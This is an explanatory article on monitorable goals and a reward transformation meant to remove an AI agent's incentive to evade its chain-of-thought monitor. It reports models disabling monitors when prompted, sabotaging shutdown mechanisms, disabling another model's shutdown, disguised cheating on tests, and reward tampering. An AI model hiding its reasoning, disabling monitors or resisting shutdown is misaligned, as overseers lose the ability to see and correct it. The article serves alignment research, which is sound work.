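# Monitorable goals: objectives that stay useful and give an AI agent no reason to evade its monitor

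## What is a monitorable goal, and why are ordinary goals not monitorable?

A monitorable goal is an objective under which an AI agent behaves the same way whether or not a monitor observes it. Rubi Hudson defined the term this way in *Defining Monitorable and Useful Goals* (2025) and proposed a method for constructing such goals. AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use AI models to monitor what other AI systems do and flag problems. This works less well if the monitored system has a reason to mislead its monitor. Hudson argues that almost any ordinary objective gives it such a reason, and that a designer can remove that reason by changing the objective.

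Suppose a developer uses a language model as a coding agent and gives it a specification and a set of unit tests, which are small programs that check whether the agent's code returns the right answers. The agent can pass the tests honestly, by writing code that meets the specification, or it can cheat, for instance by writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers. A second model reads the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer or action. If the text shows an intention to cheat, the second model reports it and the developer's system does not run the code.

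Hudson describes situations like this one as Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice. At each step the agent is in a state $s$ (here the files, the test results and the conversation so far) and takes an action $a$ (a stretch of reasoning and some code). A transition function $P$ gives the probability of each possible next state $s'$. The agent's policy $\pi$ is its rule for picking actions. A reward function $R$ assigns a number to each step, and a discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Hudson calls the pair $(R, \gamma)$ a "goal". With $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as about 9.03 now. With $\gamma = 0$ it counts as nothing, and researchers call such a goal myopic.

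The quantity that does most of the work is the action-value, the expected discounted reward of taking an action and then following a given policy:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^{\pi}(s')\big]$$

Here $V^{\pi}(s')$ is the expected discounted reward from the next state onward. An optimal policy always takes an action whose $Q$ is highest.

A monitor is a person or system that observes the agent and reports problems. An intervention is the overseers' response to a report, such as blocking an action or stopping the agent. Both are part of the environment, so they are included in $P$. An agent's action-value estimates, if accurate, therefore already account for the chance that a piece of reasoning triggers a report.

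### Hudson's definition

Hudson calls goals monitorable only when "the presence of a monitor does not cause them to change their behavior". The definition does not require good behaviour. A coding agent that cheats when nobody reads its reasoning satisfies it if the agent cheats in the same way, and reasons just as candidly, when a monitor is present. The overseers can then see the cheating and act on it.

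A monitorable goal also does not require the agent to help its monitor. Hudson gives the example of an agent whose chain of thought is unfaithful, meaning that the text does not reflect the computation behind the answer. The goal is still monitorable if the text would be unfaithful whether or not a monitor read it, but not if the agent garbles the text because a monitor reads it. An agent could also work against a monitor by producing internal activations that resist interpretability tools (tools for reading a network's inner states) or by sabotaging the monitoring equipment.

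Taken literally, the definition also excludes a change that overseers might welcome: an agent behaving better because it is observed. Suppose the coding agent works honestly when observed and cheats when unobserved. It has not hidden text or disabled anything, but the monitor's record of honest work does not show how the agent behaves when unobserved. Hudson raises this problem about AI evaluations, in which developers test a model's capabilities and alignment. Models can often tell when they are being evaluated, and change their behaviour accordingly. He would like objectives under which they behave normally anyway, or at least do not conceal that the evaluation affects their behaviour.

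### Measured monitorability

Much of the recent literature uses "monitorability" in a different sense. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) adopts a definition from Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, "a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions". The experimenter picks the property, which may concern why the model gave an answer, what steps it took (such as whether it applied a certain theorem in a proof), or some feature of the output. METR, which evaluates AI systems, also uses the word for what makes a system easier or harder to monitor. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) divides monitorability into whether a human can follow the reasoning text and whether the text contains all the reasoning that the output required. It leaves faithfulness to separate tests.

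"Measured monitorability" is a reasonable name for this family of ideas, because they all concern how well a monitor performs. It is a property of an agent and a monitor together, so a developer may raise it by installing a better monitor, without changing the agent. Hudson's property concerns what the goal rewards, so a better monitor doesn't give a goal that property.

An agent can have either property without the other. Suppose training for speed has taught the coding agent to write in a shorthand that no monitor can follow. The agent writes the same way when no monitor is present, so its goal may well be monitorable, but the monitor still misses the cheating.

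An experiment has shown the reverse case, in which a model is transparent to its monitor and acts against it in the same run. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, gave three language models coding tasks with tests they could pass only by cheating, and had a fourth model read their reasoning. The fourth model recognised the cheating almost 100% of the time, so measured monitorability was close to its maximum. But when the prompt offered a command that disabled the monitor, the models used it in 73% of runs. The prompts told the models to cheat, gave them the goal of passing "without getting caught by the monitor" and mentioned that obfuscation could help, so the 73% figure does not estimate how often models evade monitors unprompted.

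The two senses are connected if a model's reasoning becomes harder to monitor once the model knows it is being monitored, which *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) lists as an open question. In that case, a goal that is not monitorable in Hudson's sense will lower measured monitorability, and tests run before the model knew about the monitor will overstate how well the monitor works. The paper also cautions that a monitor's accuracy does not determine whether it will prevent harm.

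### A formal analogue

Hudson defines monitorability only in words, but he has formally defined a neighbouring property, corrigibility. A corrigible goal gives an agent no reason to avoid shutdown, or changes to its goal, when the request comes through designated channels. *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals*, the earlier post from which his work on monitoring derives, gives the simplest version of the formal definition. This version compares the real environment with an altered one in which requests through the designated channels fail to shut the agent down in some set of states. The goal is corrigible if the same actions are optimal in both environments, whichever set of states is chosen.

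The same test carries over to monitors. What follows is an analogue of Hudson's definition of corrigibility; he does not write it himself. Take any subset of states $S_M$. Let $P_M$ be a transition function identical to $P$, except that from states in $S_M$ the monitor's reports have no effect. Wherever $P$ gives some probability to an outcome with an intervention, $P_M$ moves that probability to the outcome that would have followed had no report gone out. A goal $(R,\gamma)$ is then monitorable if, for every state $s$ and every subset $S_M$,

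$$\arg\max_{a} Q^{\pi^*}_{P}(s,a) \;=\; \arg\max_{a} Q^{\pi^*_M}_{P_M}(s,a)$$

where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy under $P$ and $\pi^*_M$ the optimal policy under $P_M$. In words: suppress the monitor's reports anywhere, and the agent's best actions stay the same.

The phrase "every subset" matters because comparing only monitoring everywhere with monitoring nowhere would miss some evasion. Suppose the coding agent can work in repository A, where success is worth 10, or in repository B, where it is worth 9. In both, there is a 50% chance of a report, which reduces the value to 0. With monitoring everywhere, the choices are worth 5 and 4.5, and the agent picks A. With monitoring nowhere, they are worth 10 and 9, and it picks A again. But if reports are suppressed only in B, the choices are worth 5 and 9, and the agent switches to B because its goal favours work in places with less oversight.

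The counterfactual is harder to specify for monitoring than for a goal change. If a request to change an agent's goal fails to take effect, the environment is the same and the agent keeps its old goal. A monitor's intervention, however, can alter the environment itself. If the developer's system blocks a piece of code, the files end up different, and someone has to specify what would have happened had the code run. Hudson defines a stricter property for the corresponding case in corrigibility. He calls a goal *interruptible* if it is corrigible and the possibility that an update cuts an action short never changes which actions are optimal. Blocking a coding agent's output is more like cutting an action short than like changing the agent's goal between actions.

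### Why ordinary goals favour evasion

Hudson argues that ordinary goals fail this test because an agent is more likely to achieve its goal without the interference that a report brings. Almost any goal therefore gives the agent an instrumental reason (one based on usefulness to some further end) to keep the monitor from raising problems.

In a simple numerical example, passing the tests is worth 10 to the coding agent, and an intervention reduces this to 0. Evading the monitor lowers the agent's payoff by 2, perhaps because the agent must spend effort on innocent-looking reasoning and solves the problem less well as a result. Honest work is worth 6, since the problem is hard and honest attempts often fail. For now, we assume that the monitor catches every open cheat and misses every disguised one.

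| What the agent does | Value without a monitor | Value with a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats openly | 10 | 0 |
| Cheats and evades the monitor | 8 | 8 |
| Works honestly | 6 | 6 |

Without a monitor, the agent cheats openly and gets 10. With a monitor, open cheating yields nothing, so the agent's best option is evasion, which yields 8. The developer installed the monitor to see the cheating, but an optimal agent responds by hiding it. If honest work were worth 9, the monitor would make the agent switch from cheating to honest work. That would be better for the developer, but the goal would still not be monitorable, and the agent would work honestly only while monitored.

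Real monitors miss some open cheating and catch some disguised cheating. Write $L$ for what the agent loses by an intervention, $\Delta p$ for the amount by which evasion lowers the probability of one, and $c$ for the cost of evasion. Evasion beats open cheating when

$$\Delta p \cdot L > c$$

If intervention would lower the agent's score on its goal by 10 points and evading the monitor would lower it by 2, evasion raises the agent's expected score if it cuts the chance of intervention by more than 20 percentage points.

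Different safety measures act on different terms of the inequality. AI control, a research programme that has trusted models monitor more capable and possibly misaligned ones, tries to make evasion unreliable, which keeps $\Delta p$ small, and to make the agent give up more to attempt it, which raises $c$. Hudson grants that this may be enough for models of roughly human-level ability, whose attempts might fail too often to be worthwhile, but he would prefer that they had no incentive to try. His own proposal, the monitorability transformation, acts on $L$ by rewriting the goal so that an intervention does not reduce the agent's reward.

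Even an agent that does not cheat can gain by managing what its monitor sees. Suppose that honest work is worth 10 when the monitor allows it, but the monitor wrongly blocks it 30% of the time. Ordinary honest work is then worth 7 on average, while honest work that the agent disguises to look unremarkable is worth 8. Hudson's claim therefore covers almost any goal, not just bad ones.

### What the argument assumes

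*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) examines a similar argument, about agents avoiding human override in general, and states its premises more carefully than is usual. Clark acknowledges that the idea is old. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued years ago that agents with very different final goals would tend to protect themselves and preserve their goals.

One premise is that the agent is goal-directed, meaning that its behaviour is well approximated as maximising some objective. This does not require consciousness or malice. Clark adds that the agent must treat its goal as settled. An agent that is unsure what its objective should be can learn from being overridden, and under suitable conditions this gives it an incentive to defer instead.

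This matters for the requirement that interventions lower the value of the goal. If the coding agent's goal is to pass the tests, a blocked submission lowers that value by 10. If its goal is to write the program that the developer has in mind, and the monitor's report leads the developer to explain what that is, the intervention may well help the agent achieve its goal. The table above assumes that interventions lower the value, which is the natural assumption for a reward that depends only on test results.

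For deliberate evasion, the argument also requires that the agent be aware of the monitor. An agent with no information that anything reads its reasoning has no reason to disguise it. Hudson allows that training can also produce evasion by accident, without this awareness. If outputs that the monitor happens to miss get more reward than outputs it flags, training will strengthen whatever produced them, whether or not the model represents a monitor internally.

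Even if every premise holds, the argument does not show that the agent will evade its monitor. The philosopher Gallow has argued that agents with randomly selected desires would only be biased towards the supposedly universal subgoals, with no guarantee of pursuing them, and that the bias towards self-preservation in particular does not hold up. Clark answers that the incentive to avoid override does not depend on any claim about typical desires, because if a goal takes time to achieve, a shutdown before that time lowers its attainment by definition. He concedes, though, that an argument that establishes the direction of an incentive but not its size does not predict behaviour. The same limit applies to the inequality. A positive loss gives the agent some reason to evade, but the agent will not act on it if the drawbacks of evasion are large enough.

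### Whether present models optimise anything

The most disputed premise is that the agent chooses its actions to pursue a goal. Developers train language models with rewards, but that does not mean the trained model pursues reward, or any single thing. A commenter on *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals* objected to Hudson that whatever trained agents end up optimising for, if anything, it is not reward.

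Hudson largely agreed. He thinks current models are not optimising for reward, "or anything". That would reduce the danger, because much of the pressure to resist oversight comes from having a goal to protect. He expects this to be temporary, since developers want better performance and goal-directed models may deliver it. He also argues that a well-designed reward is useful either way, because training on it reinforces acceptance of oversight at every step, and reinforcement shapes a model's habits whether or not the model optimises anything. This is a fair reply, but the mathematical argument that a goal is monitorable applies only to an optimiser. If a model is a bundle of trained habits, the claim is a guess about how training generalises, and only experiments can support it.

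Some philosophers doubt that there is a definite answer to whether a system has a given goal. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) examine a leading definition, on which a system is goal-directed to the extent that assuming it optimises some objective predicts its choices well. Their example is a mouse in a maze with no cheese. Every path is equally good for obtaining cheese, so random wandering is indistinguishable from a determined search. They also ask how an observer could tell a goal, such as winning a tennis match, from a slightly more specific one, such as winning it by a certain margin. They conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively and that a score for it reflects only how well a formal model fits the system.

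The point about specificity matters for monitoring because "pass the tests" and "pass the tests, and evade any monitor that the overseers act on" lead to the same behaviour throughout a training run in which nobody acts on the monitor's reports. Hudson himself notes that such a run contains no examples that separate the two goals, and that a model aware of its situation might learn either. The rest of the critique is less damaging than its title suggests. Clark observes that the argument about incentives holds for whichever objective predicts the behaviour well, so it does not require a single true objective. The property that Hudson cares about is also visible in behaviour, so one can test for it by comparing how an agent acts with and without a monitor, even if it remains unclear what the agent really pursues.

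### Evidence from shutdown experiments

The nearest large body of evidence concerns shutdown, which is one kind of intervention. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen language models. Each model had a simple task in an environment with a shutdown mechanism. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the mechanism to finish the task. Some did so in up to 97% of trials (95% confidence interval 96 to 98%) despite an explicit instruction not to interfere.

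Results differed greatly between models and also depended on the strength, clarity and position of the instruction to allow shutdown. Models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's messages. Schlatter and colleagues found this surprising because developers generally intend the system prompt to carry more authority.

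How much of this reflects a drive to survive is disputed. In *Self Preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team re-examined an environment of this type built by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, in which a model solving a series of maths problems learns partway through that requesting the next one will trigger a shutdown. The team read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and found that the model was misguidedly trying to complete what it took to be its main task. It often treated the shutdown notice as part of a puzzle. When the team specified in the prompt that complying with shutdown took priority over the task, Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped resisting, as did OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini when given the same wording.

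Unclear instructions do not fully explain why models resist shutdown. Palisade also told models that allowing shutdown took precedence over "literally any other instruction". According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, this mostly lowered resistance, but Grok 4's rose from 93% to 97%.

In the discussion under the DeepMind write-up, a team member distinguished two possible explanations for a model resisting shutdown. The model might resist because shutdown would keep it from completing its assignment, or because it has acquired a general tendency to preserve itself across contexts. He thought the results gave evidence only for the first, which worried him less because overseers can add a constraint to the prompt. A critic replied that the theory predicts this same narrow reasoning for every assignment, and that developers cannot write a constraint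 for each unwanted action it leads to.

The argument for monitorable goals requires only the narrow kind. The calculation in the table applies to a coding agent that is told to pass its tests and knows a report would stop it, even if the agent has no attachment to its own existence. The shutdown results are therefore some evidence that current models will act against an intervention that would keep them from completing a task. They are weaker evidence about monitors, because the models tampered with the intervention itself and did not need to mislead an observer. Because the results also depend on wording, the 97% figure may not hold in ordinary use.

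Later evidence on that is mixed. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports a Google DeepMind study in which scheming and sabotage for self-preservation fell to almost nothing when the prompts no longer stressed the importance of the goal. The researchers added that business users almost never include such language in their prompts. A team from Berkeley and Santa Cruz also left it out, but saw Gemini 3 Flash disable the shutdown mechanism of another model, with which it had a history of friendly interaction, in 99.7% of trials. The instrumental argument does not easily explain this result, since the shutdown threatened a different model and the prompts did not stress finishing a task. If the result holds up, models sometimes work against oversight for reasons other than advancing their assigned goal, and changing that goal might not remove those reasons.

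## How can a goal be rewritten so that evading the monitor gains nothing?

The monitorability transformation turns any goal $(R,\gamma)$ into a second goal $(R_M,\gamma_M)$. An agent that optimises the second goal works towards the same ends but gains nothing by evading its monitor. Hudson adapted the rule from his corrigibility transformation, which does the same for shutdown and goal changes. The rule makes four changes, and each one after the first fixes a problem left by the one before. It makes the agent myopic, lets it cancel the monitor's reports without penalty, rewards every action as if the agent had cancelled them, and adds a small bonus for leaving the reports alone.

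### A myopic agent that still plans

Myopia removes much of the reason to evade a monitor, because an agent mostly loses later reward when overseers stop it. But myopia also makes the agent nearly useless for long tasks. Suppose the coding agent has to write a helper function, write the main program, and then submit both. It receives a reward of 10 only when the submission passes the tests. The first two steps earn nothing, so a myopic agent has no reason to take them.

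The remedy is to pay the agent, at each step, the action-value of what it does:

$$R_1(s,a,s') = Q^{\pi^*}_{(R,\gamma)}(s,a), \qquad \gamma_1 = 0$$

The subscript on $Q$ means that the rewards and discounting come from the original goal. If the original discount factor is 0.95, writing the helper function immediately earns about 9.03, because it leads to a reward of 10 two steps later. Writing the main program then earns 9.5, and submitting earns 10. A detour at the start that delays the submission by one step earns only 8.57. The agent therefore carries out the whole plan even though it maximizes only its current reward. The same holds for any goal, since an optimal policy for the original goal also picks the action with the highest $Q$ at every step.

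Myopia alone does not make a goal monitorable. The calculation of $Q$ now includes the foresight, so the agent still has a reason to evade the monitor. Because an accurate $Q$ accounts for the monitor, open cheating still has a value of 0 and disguised cheating a value of 8, and the myopic agent disguises its cheating. Standard actor-critic training already resembles this arrangement, since one part of the model, the critic, estimates values and another, the actor, learns to choose actions with high estimates.

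### The free override

The second change lets the agent decide at every step whether to override the monitor, in addition to choosing a base action $a$. The set of actions becomes $A = A_{\text{base}} \times \{0,1\}$, where $a_0$ means taking $a$ and overriding the monitor, and $a_1$ means taking $a$ and accepting monitoring. For the coding agent, an override might be a command that rewrites the reasoning text before the monitor's report goes out, edits the report, or vetoes the monitor's decision to escalate to a human. Overriding must take nothing away from the agent's work on the task.

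Giving the agent a switch that silences its monitor gives a definite meaning to the reward it could expect from an action if no report had any effect. Asking a model to predict what happens when the monitor raises no alarm is a different question. If the monitor catches open cheating almost every time, a missing alarm points to unusual circumstances, perhaps a crashed monitor or tampered logs, and the prediction will reflect those circumstances too. The agent's own choice to use the switch isn't evidence of a crash or tampering. Developers can also check predictions of what happens after an override by letting the agent use the switch now and then and recording the results.

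None of this requires deceiving the agent. The agent can know that the monitor is real, that the override works, and what the overseers will do if it accepts monitoring.

With the override available, an agent pursuing the original goal no longer has a reason to disguise its cheating, because disguised cheating is worth 8 and open cheating with an override is worth 10. The override gives the same protection without a penalty. The agent therefore overrides every time, which is no better for the overseers. But the designer built the override channel and can attach rewards to it, whereas the designer may not know all the ways an agent could mislead a monitor.

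### The formula

The third change gives accepting monitoring the same reward as overriding. Whatever base action the agent takes, it earns $Q(s,a_0)$, the value that the action would have with an override, whether or not it overrides. It is now indifferent between the two. The fourth change is a bonus $\delta$ for accepting, which breaks the tie. Together these give the monitorability transformation:

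$$R_M(s,a_i,s') = Q^{\pi^*}_{(R,\gamma)}(s,a_0) + \delta\cdot\mathbb{I}(i=1), \qquad \gamma_M = 0$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $a$ is the base action, and $i$ is the override decision (0 to override, 1 to accept). The next state $s'$ appears on the left only because reward functions in general may depend on it. The $Q$ term is the expected discounted reward, under the original goal, of taking $a$ with an override and then following that goal's optimal policy $\pi^*$. The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the bracketed condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $\delta$ is any positive number.

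With $\delta = 1$, the two goals rank the options in the coding example as follows.

| What the agent does | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats openly and overrides | 10 | 10 |
| Cheats openly and accepts monitoring | 0 | 11 |
| Cheats, evades and overrides | 8 | 8 |
| Cheats, evades and accepts monitoring | 8 | 9 |

Under the new goal, the agent's best option is to cheat openly and accept monitoring, which was its worst option under the original goal. The monitor then reports the cheating, and the developer's system does not run the code. The agent still earns 11, because its reward measures how well the action would have served the original goal had the agent overridden the monitor, not what actually happens afterwards.

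The transformation also doesn't change the agent's preference for cheating. Honest work is worth 6 under the original goal, so it earns 7 under the new one when the agent accepts monitoring, which is still less than open cheating earns. The developer can now see the cheating clearly and has a chance to stop it. The benefit is different for an honest agent whose monitor sometimes blocks its work by mistake, because the agent no longer gains by disguising that work. Under the original goal, disguising it was worth 8 and leaving it undisguised was worth 7. Under the transformed goal, with monitoring accepted, disguising it is worth 9 and leaving it undisguised is worth 11.

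### Why the size of the bonus does not matter

The bonus is the same for every base action, so it cannot change which base action is best:

$$\max_{a,\,i}\big[Q(s,a_0) + \delta\cdot\mathbb{I}(i=1)\big] = \max_{a} Q(s,a_0) + \delta$$

With $\delta = 0.01$, open cheating earns 10.01 and disguised cheating 8.01. With $\delta = 1{,}000$, they earn 1,010 and 1,008. The gap is always 2, the cost of evasion. (If evasion costs nothing, the gap closes, and the agent has no reason to prefer either.)

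Adding a bonus to the original goal would not achieve the same result. Suppose the developer gives the coding agent a bonus $b$ for leaving the override unused and changes nothing else. The value of open cheating with monitoring accepted rises from 0 to $b$, but the value of disguised cheating with monitoring accepted rises from 8 to $8+b$, so the agent still disguises its cheating however large $b$ is. The developer could instead give the bonus only when overseers actually intervene. A bonus above 10 would then make open cheating with monitoring accepted the best option, but the agent would also have a reason to provoke interventions, and to set the bonus the developer would have to know how much was at stake in every state. In Hudson's formula, the agent receives $\delta$ for accepting monitoring whether or not a report follows, so it has no reason to seek a report.

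The bonus also shows why the discount factor has to be zero. If the agent still used a discount factor of 0.95, an endless bonus of 1 per step would be worth 20, twice as much as passing the tests. The agent would then have a reason to prolong its work and to avoid anything that might stop the bonuses, including an intervention. With $\gamma_M = 0$, later bonuses are worth nothing to it.

### What Theorem 1 proves

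The formal support for this comes from the corrigibility paper, which uses the same formula except that the free option is to reject updates (shutdown or a change of goal). Theorem 1 applies to every "basic" goal, meaning one that depends only on the external environment and the agent's actions. According to the theorem, the transformed goal is corrigible, and until an update arrives, an agent pursuing it does exactly as well by the original goal's standard as an agent pursuing the original goal directly.

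The claim about performance requires the environment to respond to the agent in the same way whichever of the two goals it has, apart from the chance that the goal itself survives. People might break this condition by treating an agent differently because they know its goal is corrigible. Hudson expects this would usually help the corrigible agent, since people would be more willing to cooperate with it.

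To prove corrigibility, we must show that the best actions stay the same if updates sent through the designated channels fail to take effect in some set of states. Because the discount factor is zero, the best actions are those with the highest immediate reward, $Q(s,a_0) + \delta\cdot\mathbb{I}(i=1)$. An agent that takes $a_0$ rejects updates anyway, so their failure doesn't change what follows $a_0$, and $Q(s,a_0)$ keeps its value. The rewards are therefore the same in both environments, and so are the best actions.

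If we take any optimal policy for the original goal, keep its base actions, and change every rejection to an acceptance, the new policy is optimal for the transformed goal, because both goals rank base actions by the same $Q(s,a_0)$. Accepting and rejecting lead to the same next states as long as nobody sends an update, so the two policies produce the same sequences of events, with the same probabilities, until the first update. The update changes only the agent's goal, and a basic goal places no value on the agent's goal, so both policies have the same expected reward up to that point.

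Hudson states the corresponding result for monitors without writing out a proof, saying that it can be shown in a similar way and that the proof "essentially falls out of the definitions". One can check most of this using the formal analogue of monitorability, in which the monitor's reports have no effect in some set of states $S_M$. An override already cancels the report, so suppressing the report as well changes nothing that follows $a_0$. If overriding is never worse for the original goal than accepting, the agent can expect to override at later steps too, so suppressing reports there also changes nothing. $Q(s,a_0)$ and the best actions are therefore the same in both environments.

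The proviso can fail when a report helps the agent. For this case, in the corrigibility setting, Hudson suggests rewarding the agent with the higher of $Q(s,a_0)$ and $Q(s,a_1)$. Suppose one approach to the program is worth 10, and another is worth 5 without a report and 12 with one. Under the modified rule the agent picks the second approach, but it would switch to the first if the reports stopped. Its goal is no longer monitorable in the strict sense, though overseers might not mind an agent that seeks their help.

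### What the construction cannot avoid

A result in the corrigibility paper suggests that a better formula would not remove the agent's reward for a blocked attempt. A goal is interruptible if the chance of being interrupted never affects what the agent chooses. Hudson proves that the corrigibility transformation always produces an interruptible goal. The argument is nearly the same as in Theorem 1, because an agent that rejects updates is never interrupted and $Q(s,a_0)$ does not change when interruptions become impossible. Blocking the coding agent's output is a kind of interruption, so this result matters more for monitors than corrigibility alone does.

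He also proves a partial converse. If every action has an alternative that is nearly the same but more likely to draw an update, then every interruptible goal must be non-consequentialist, meaning that the reward cannot depend on what actually follows the action. For example, suppose an agent can write the same program in two ways, one of which is more likely to lead overseers to stop the agent halfway. If the reward depends on the finished program, the agent prefers the way that is less likely to be stopped. It would be indifferent if it could not be interrupted, so the possibility of interruption affects its choice. The only general way to prevent this is to make the reward independent of the actual result.

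The paper also shows that, in an environment where updates cannot displace the agent's goal, no other corrigible goal leads to better performance than the transformed one, as judged by the original goal. Hudson's formula may still not be the only one worth using, because another corrigible goal could match its performance or be easier to train.

### Why the reward comes before the action

The transformed reward depends on the current state, the base action and the override decision, but not on the next state, so a training system can compute it after the agent has chosen an action and before the action takes effect. Hudson relies on this timing to remove the agent's incentive to tamper with its reward.

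Suppose the coding agent can run a command that overwrites the file of value estimates, setting every estimate to 1,000. If the training system computed the reward after the command had run, the agent would earn 1,000 for running it. If the system computes the reward before the command runs, it uses the intact estimates, which measure how much the command helps to pass the tests. The command doesn't help and delays the submission by a step, so it earns 9.5, while submitting straight away earns 10 (leaving out the bonus, which is the same for both).

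Rewarding the agent early would not be enough if it cared about later steps, because it would give up half a point now for inflated rewards afterwards. The zero discount factor removes that incentive by making the agent value only the current step's reward.

The corrigibility paper extends the argument to an agent that has learned a slightly wrong goal. During training, the intended results and the reward signal occur together, so an agent may come to value the signal itself. Such an agent could gain by changing its goal to one that is easier to satisfy. Hudson proves that it has no incentive to do this if its learned goal is still myopic and agrees with the transformed reward in the states that training covered, where the agent had the intended goal. This is because any change to the goal would again come too late to affect the current reward. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that has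 learned to value later rewards.

### Agents that create other agents

An agent may create sub-agents to do part of its work or a successor to take over from it. Hudson calls both secondary agents. A monitorable agent is of little use if it hands its work to agents that evade their monitors, and an ordinary goal gives it two reasons to create such agents. Monitorable secondary agents may cost more to train, and they are less likely to achieve what their creator wants because reports on them can lead to interventions.

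Suppose the coding agent can delegate to an unmonitorable sub-agent, which is worth 10, or to a monitorable one, which costs 1 more to train and so is worth 9 if it isn't reported. A monitor reports on the monitorable one half the time, and a report reduces its value to 0, so it is worth 4.5 on average. The coding agent could also do everything itself, which is worth 6. A penalty of 5 for creating unmonitorable agents reduces the value of the unmonitorable sub-agent to 5. Doing everything itself is then worth the most, so the coding agent stops delegating altogether.

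Hudson therefore extends the override as well. The original agent can cancel reports on itself, the agents it creates, the agents those agents create, and so on. A report takes effect only if the monitored agent and all of its predecessors let it through. The reward now values each action as if the agent overrode all these reports, and the agent earns the bonus for overriding none of them. In the example, the monitorable sub-agent's value returns to 9 because the calculation ignores interventions. With the penalty still in place, the options are worth 5, 9 and 6 before the bonus, so the coding agent creates the monitorable sub-agent.

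The corrigibility paper gives a formula for this extension. Carried over to monitoring, with $\mathcal{U}$ as the set of actions that create unmonitorable agents, it becomes

$$R(s,a_i,s') = Q^{\pi^*}_{(R,\gamma)}(s,a_0) - \delta_P\cdot\mathbb{I}(a\in\mathcal{U}) + \delta\cdot\mathbb{I}(i=1)$$

where $a_0$ now means overriding all reports and $a_1$ overriding none, and the discount factor is again zero. The penalty $\delta_P$ has to be larger than the difference between the highest and lowest values that $Q$ can take. Unlike the bonus $\delta$, it is meant to change which base action the agent chooses, so its size does matter.

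Hudson writes that an agent with the extended goal pursues the original ends just as effectively, but it can do worse when the best plan under the original goal involves creating an unmonitorable agent. In the example, the coding agent chooses a sub-agent worth 9, whereas under the original goal it would have chosen one worth 10. The corresponding theorem in the corrigibility paper compares performance under the goal that already includes the penalty, so it does not limit how much worse the agent can do on the original goal.

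The extension also assumes that someone can say which actions create a new agent. A program that calls a language model in a loop is arguably an agent and a script that sorts files probably isn't, but many programs fall between the two. For the near term, Hudson suggests approximating these actions as those that train a neural network on a goal without the desired property. Engineers would also have to build the infrastructure for one agent to veto reports on many others.

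### Training a model on the new reward

Outside toy problems, nobody can calculate $Q(s,a_0)$ exactly, so a model has to estimate it. Hudson proposes a training setup with four parts. A source of rewards, such as a reward model based on human judgments, scores results under the original goal. A conditional reward model estimates $Q(s,a_0)$, and adding the bonus to this estimate gives the transformed reward. A critic predicts the transformed reward while the agent is still producing its action. The critic is needed because a language model's action may be thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and a single reward at the end gives little information about which tokens contributed to it. The actor chooses the tokens.

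The conditional reward model should be an extra output layer, or "head", on the agent's own network, so that it uses the same internal processing as the actor. Its estimates then draw on everything the agent knows, and it is reasonable to treat them as the agent's own beliefs. If a separate, weaker model made the estimates, the agent's reward would depend on that model's mistakes, and training could teach the agent to exploit them.

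Training the estimates is straightforward when the monitor raises no alarm. The developers adjust the model to reduce the squared difference between an action's predicted value and the discounted reward that followed. Overriding and accepting lead to the same results when there is no intervention, so a single episode provides data for both. If the monitor flags an action only some of the time, the episodes in which it does not flag the action also show what an override would have achieved.

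After an intervention, the rewards no longer show what would have happened with an override. Suppose the coding agent writes a helper function and then a cheating program, and overseers stop it at the second step. If the developers recorded the actual result, 0, as the outcome of writing the helper function, the model would learn to value that first step less because of the risk of being caught, and $Q$ would again include a reason to evade the monitor. Hudson's solution is to discard what happened after the intervention and substitute the model's own estimate of the blocked action's value with an override. If that estimate is 9.5, the first step gets a training target of $0.95 \times 9.5$, or about 9.03, as though nobody had intervened.

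If the monitor always catches a certain kind of action, though, the model gets no data on what that action would have led to, and its estimate is a guess. So the agent has to override the monitor sometimes during training. Hudson suggests giving the agent the bonus for overriding with a set probability, which could change over time. The basic formula in effect sets this probability at zero. He suspects, but has not proved, that the required frequency of overrides falls to zero in the limit. Until it does, some actions that the monitor would have stopped will go ahead, which is a good reason to start in a simulated environment.

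The training system samples several of the actor's possible actions, calculates the transformed reward for each, and averages these rewards, weighted by how likely the actor was to choose each action. It then makes actions with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. If the coding agent chooses among the four options in the table with equal probability, the average is 9.5. Open cheating is 1.5 above the average if the agent accepts monitoring and 0.5 above if it overrides the monitor. Disguised cheating is 0.5 below if the agent accepts monitoring and 1.5 below if it overrides the monitor. Once the disguised options have become rare, the average rises to about 10.5. Open cheating with an override is then below average, so training starts to make it less likely too. The corrigibility paper recommends that whenever the system samples the accepting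 version of an action, it also adds the overriding version to the batch, and vice versa, so that every update compares the two directly.

Hudson writes that this training never reinforces ways of tricking the monitor. That is true when a disguised action is compared with the same action undisguised, which always earns more. But training reinforces an action according to how its reward compares with the average for everything the actor tries. If honest work, which earns 6 or 7, is added to the other options and all are equally likely, the average drops to 8.5, below the 9 earned by disguised cheating with monitoring accepted. Early in training, a model that knows mostly honest work and a few disguised cheats would therefore become more likely to cheat in disguise, until it discovered open cheating.

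The estimates can also create a problem, because a model trained to predict the consequences of actions accurately may gain by steering the agent towards actions whose consequences are easy to predict. For the corrigibility version, Hudson proposes two critics that compete in a zero-sum game, so each gains only by being more accurate than its rival. An action that is easy to predict helps both equally, so neither benefits from steering the agent towards it.

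### Why not ignore the monitor during training?

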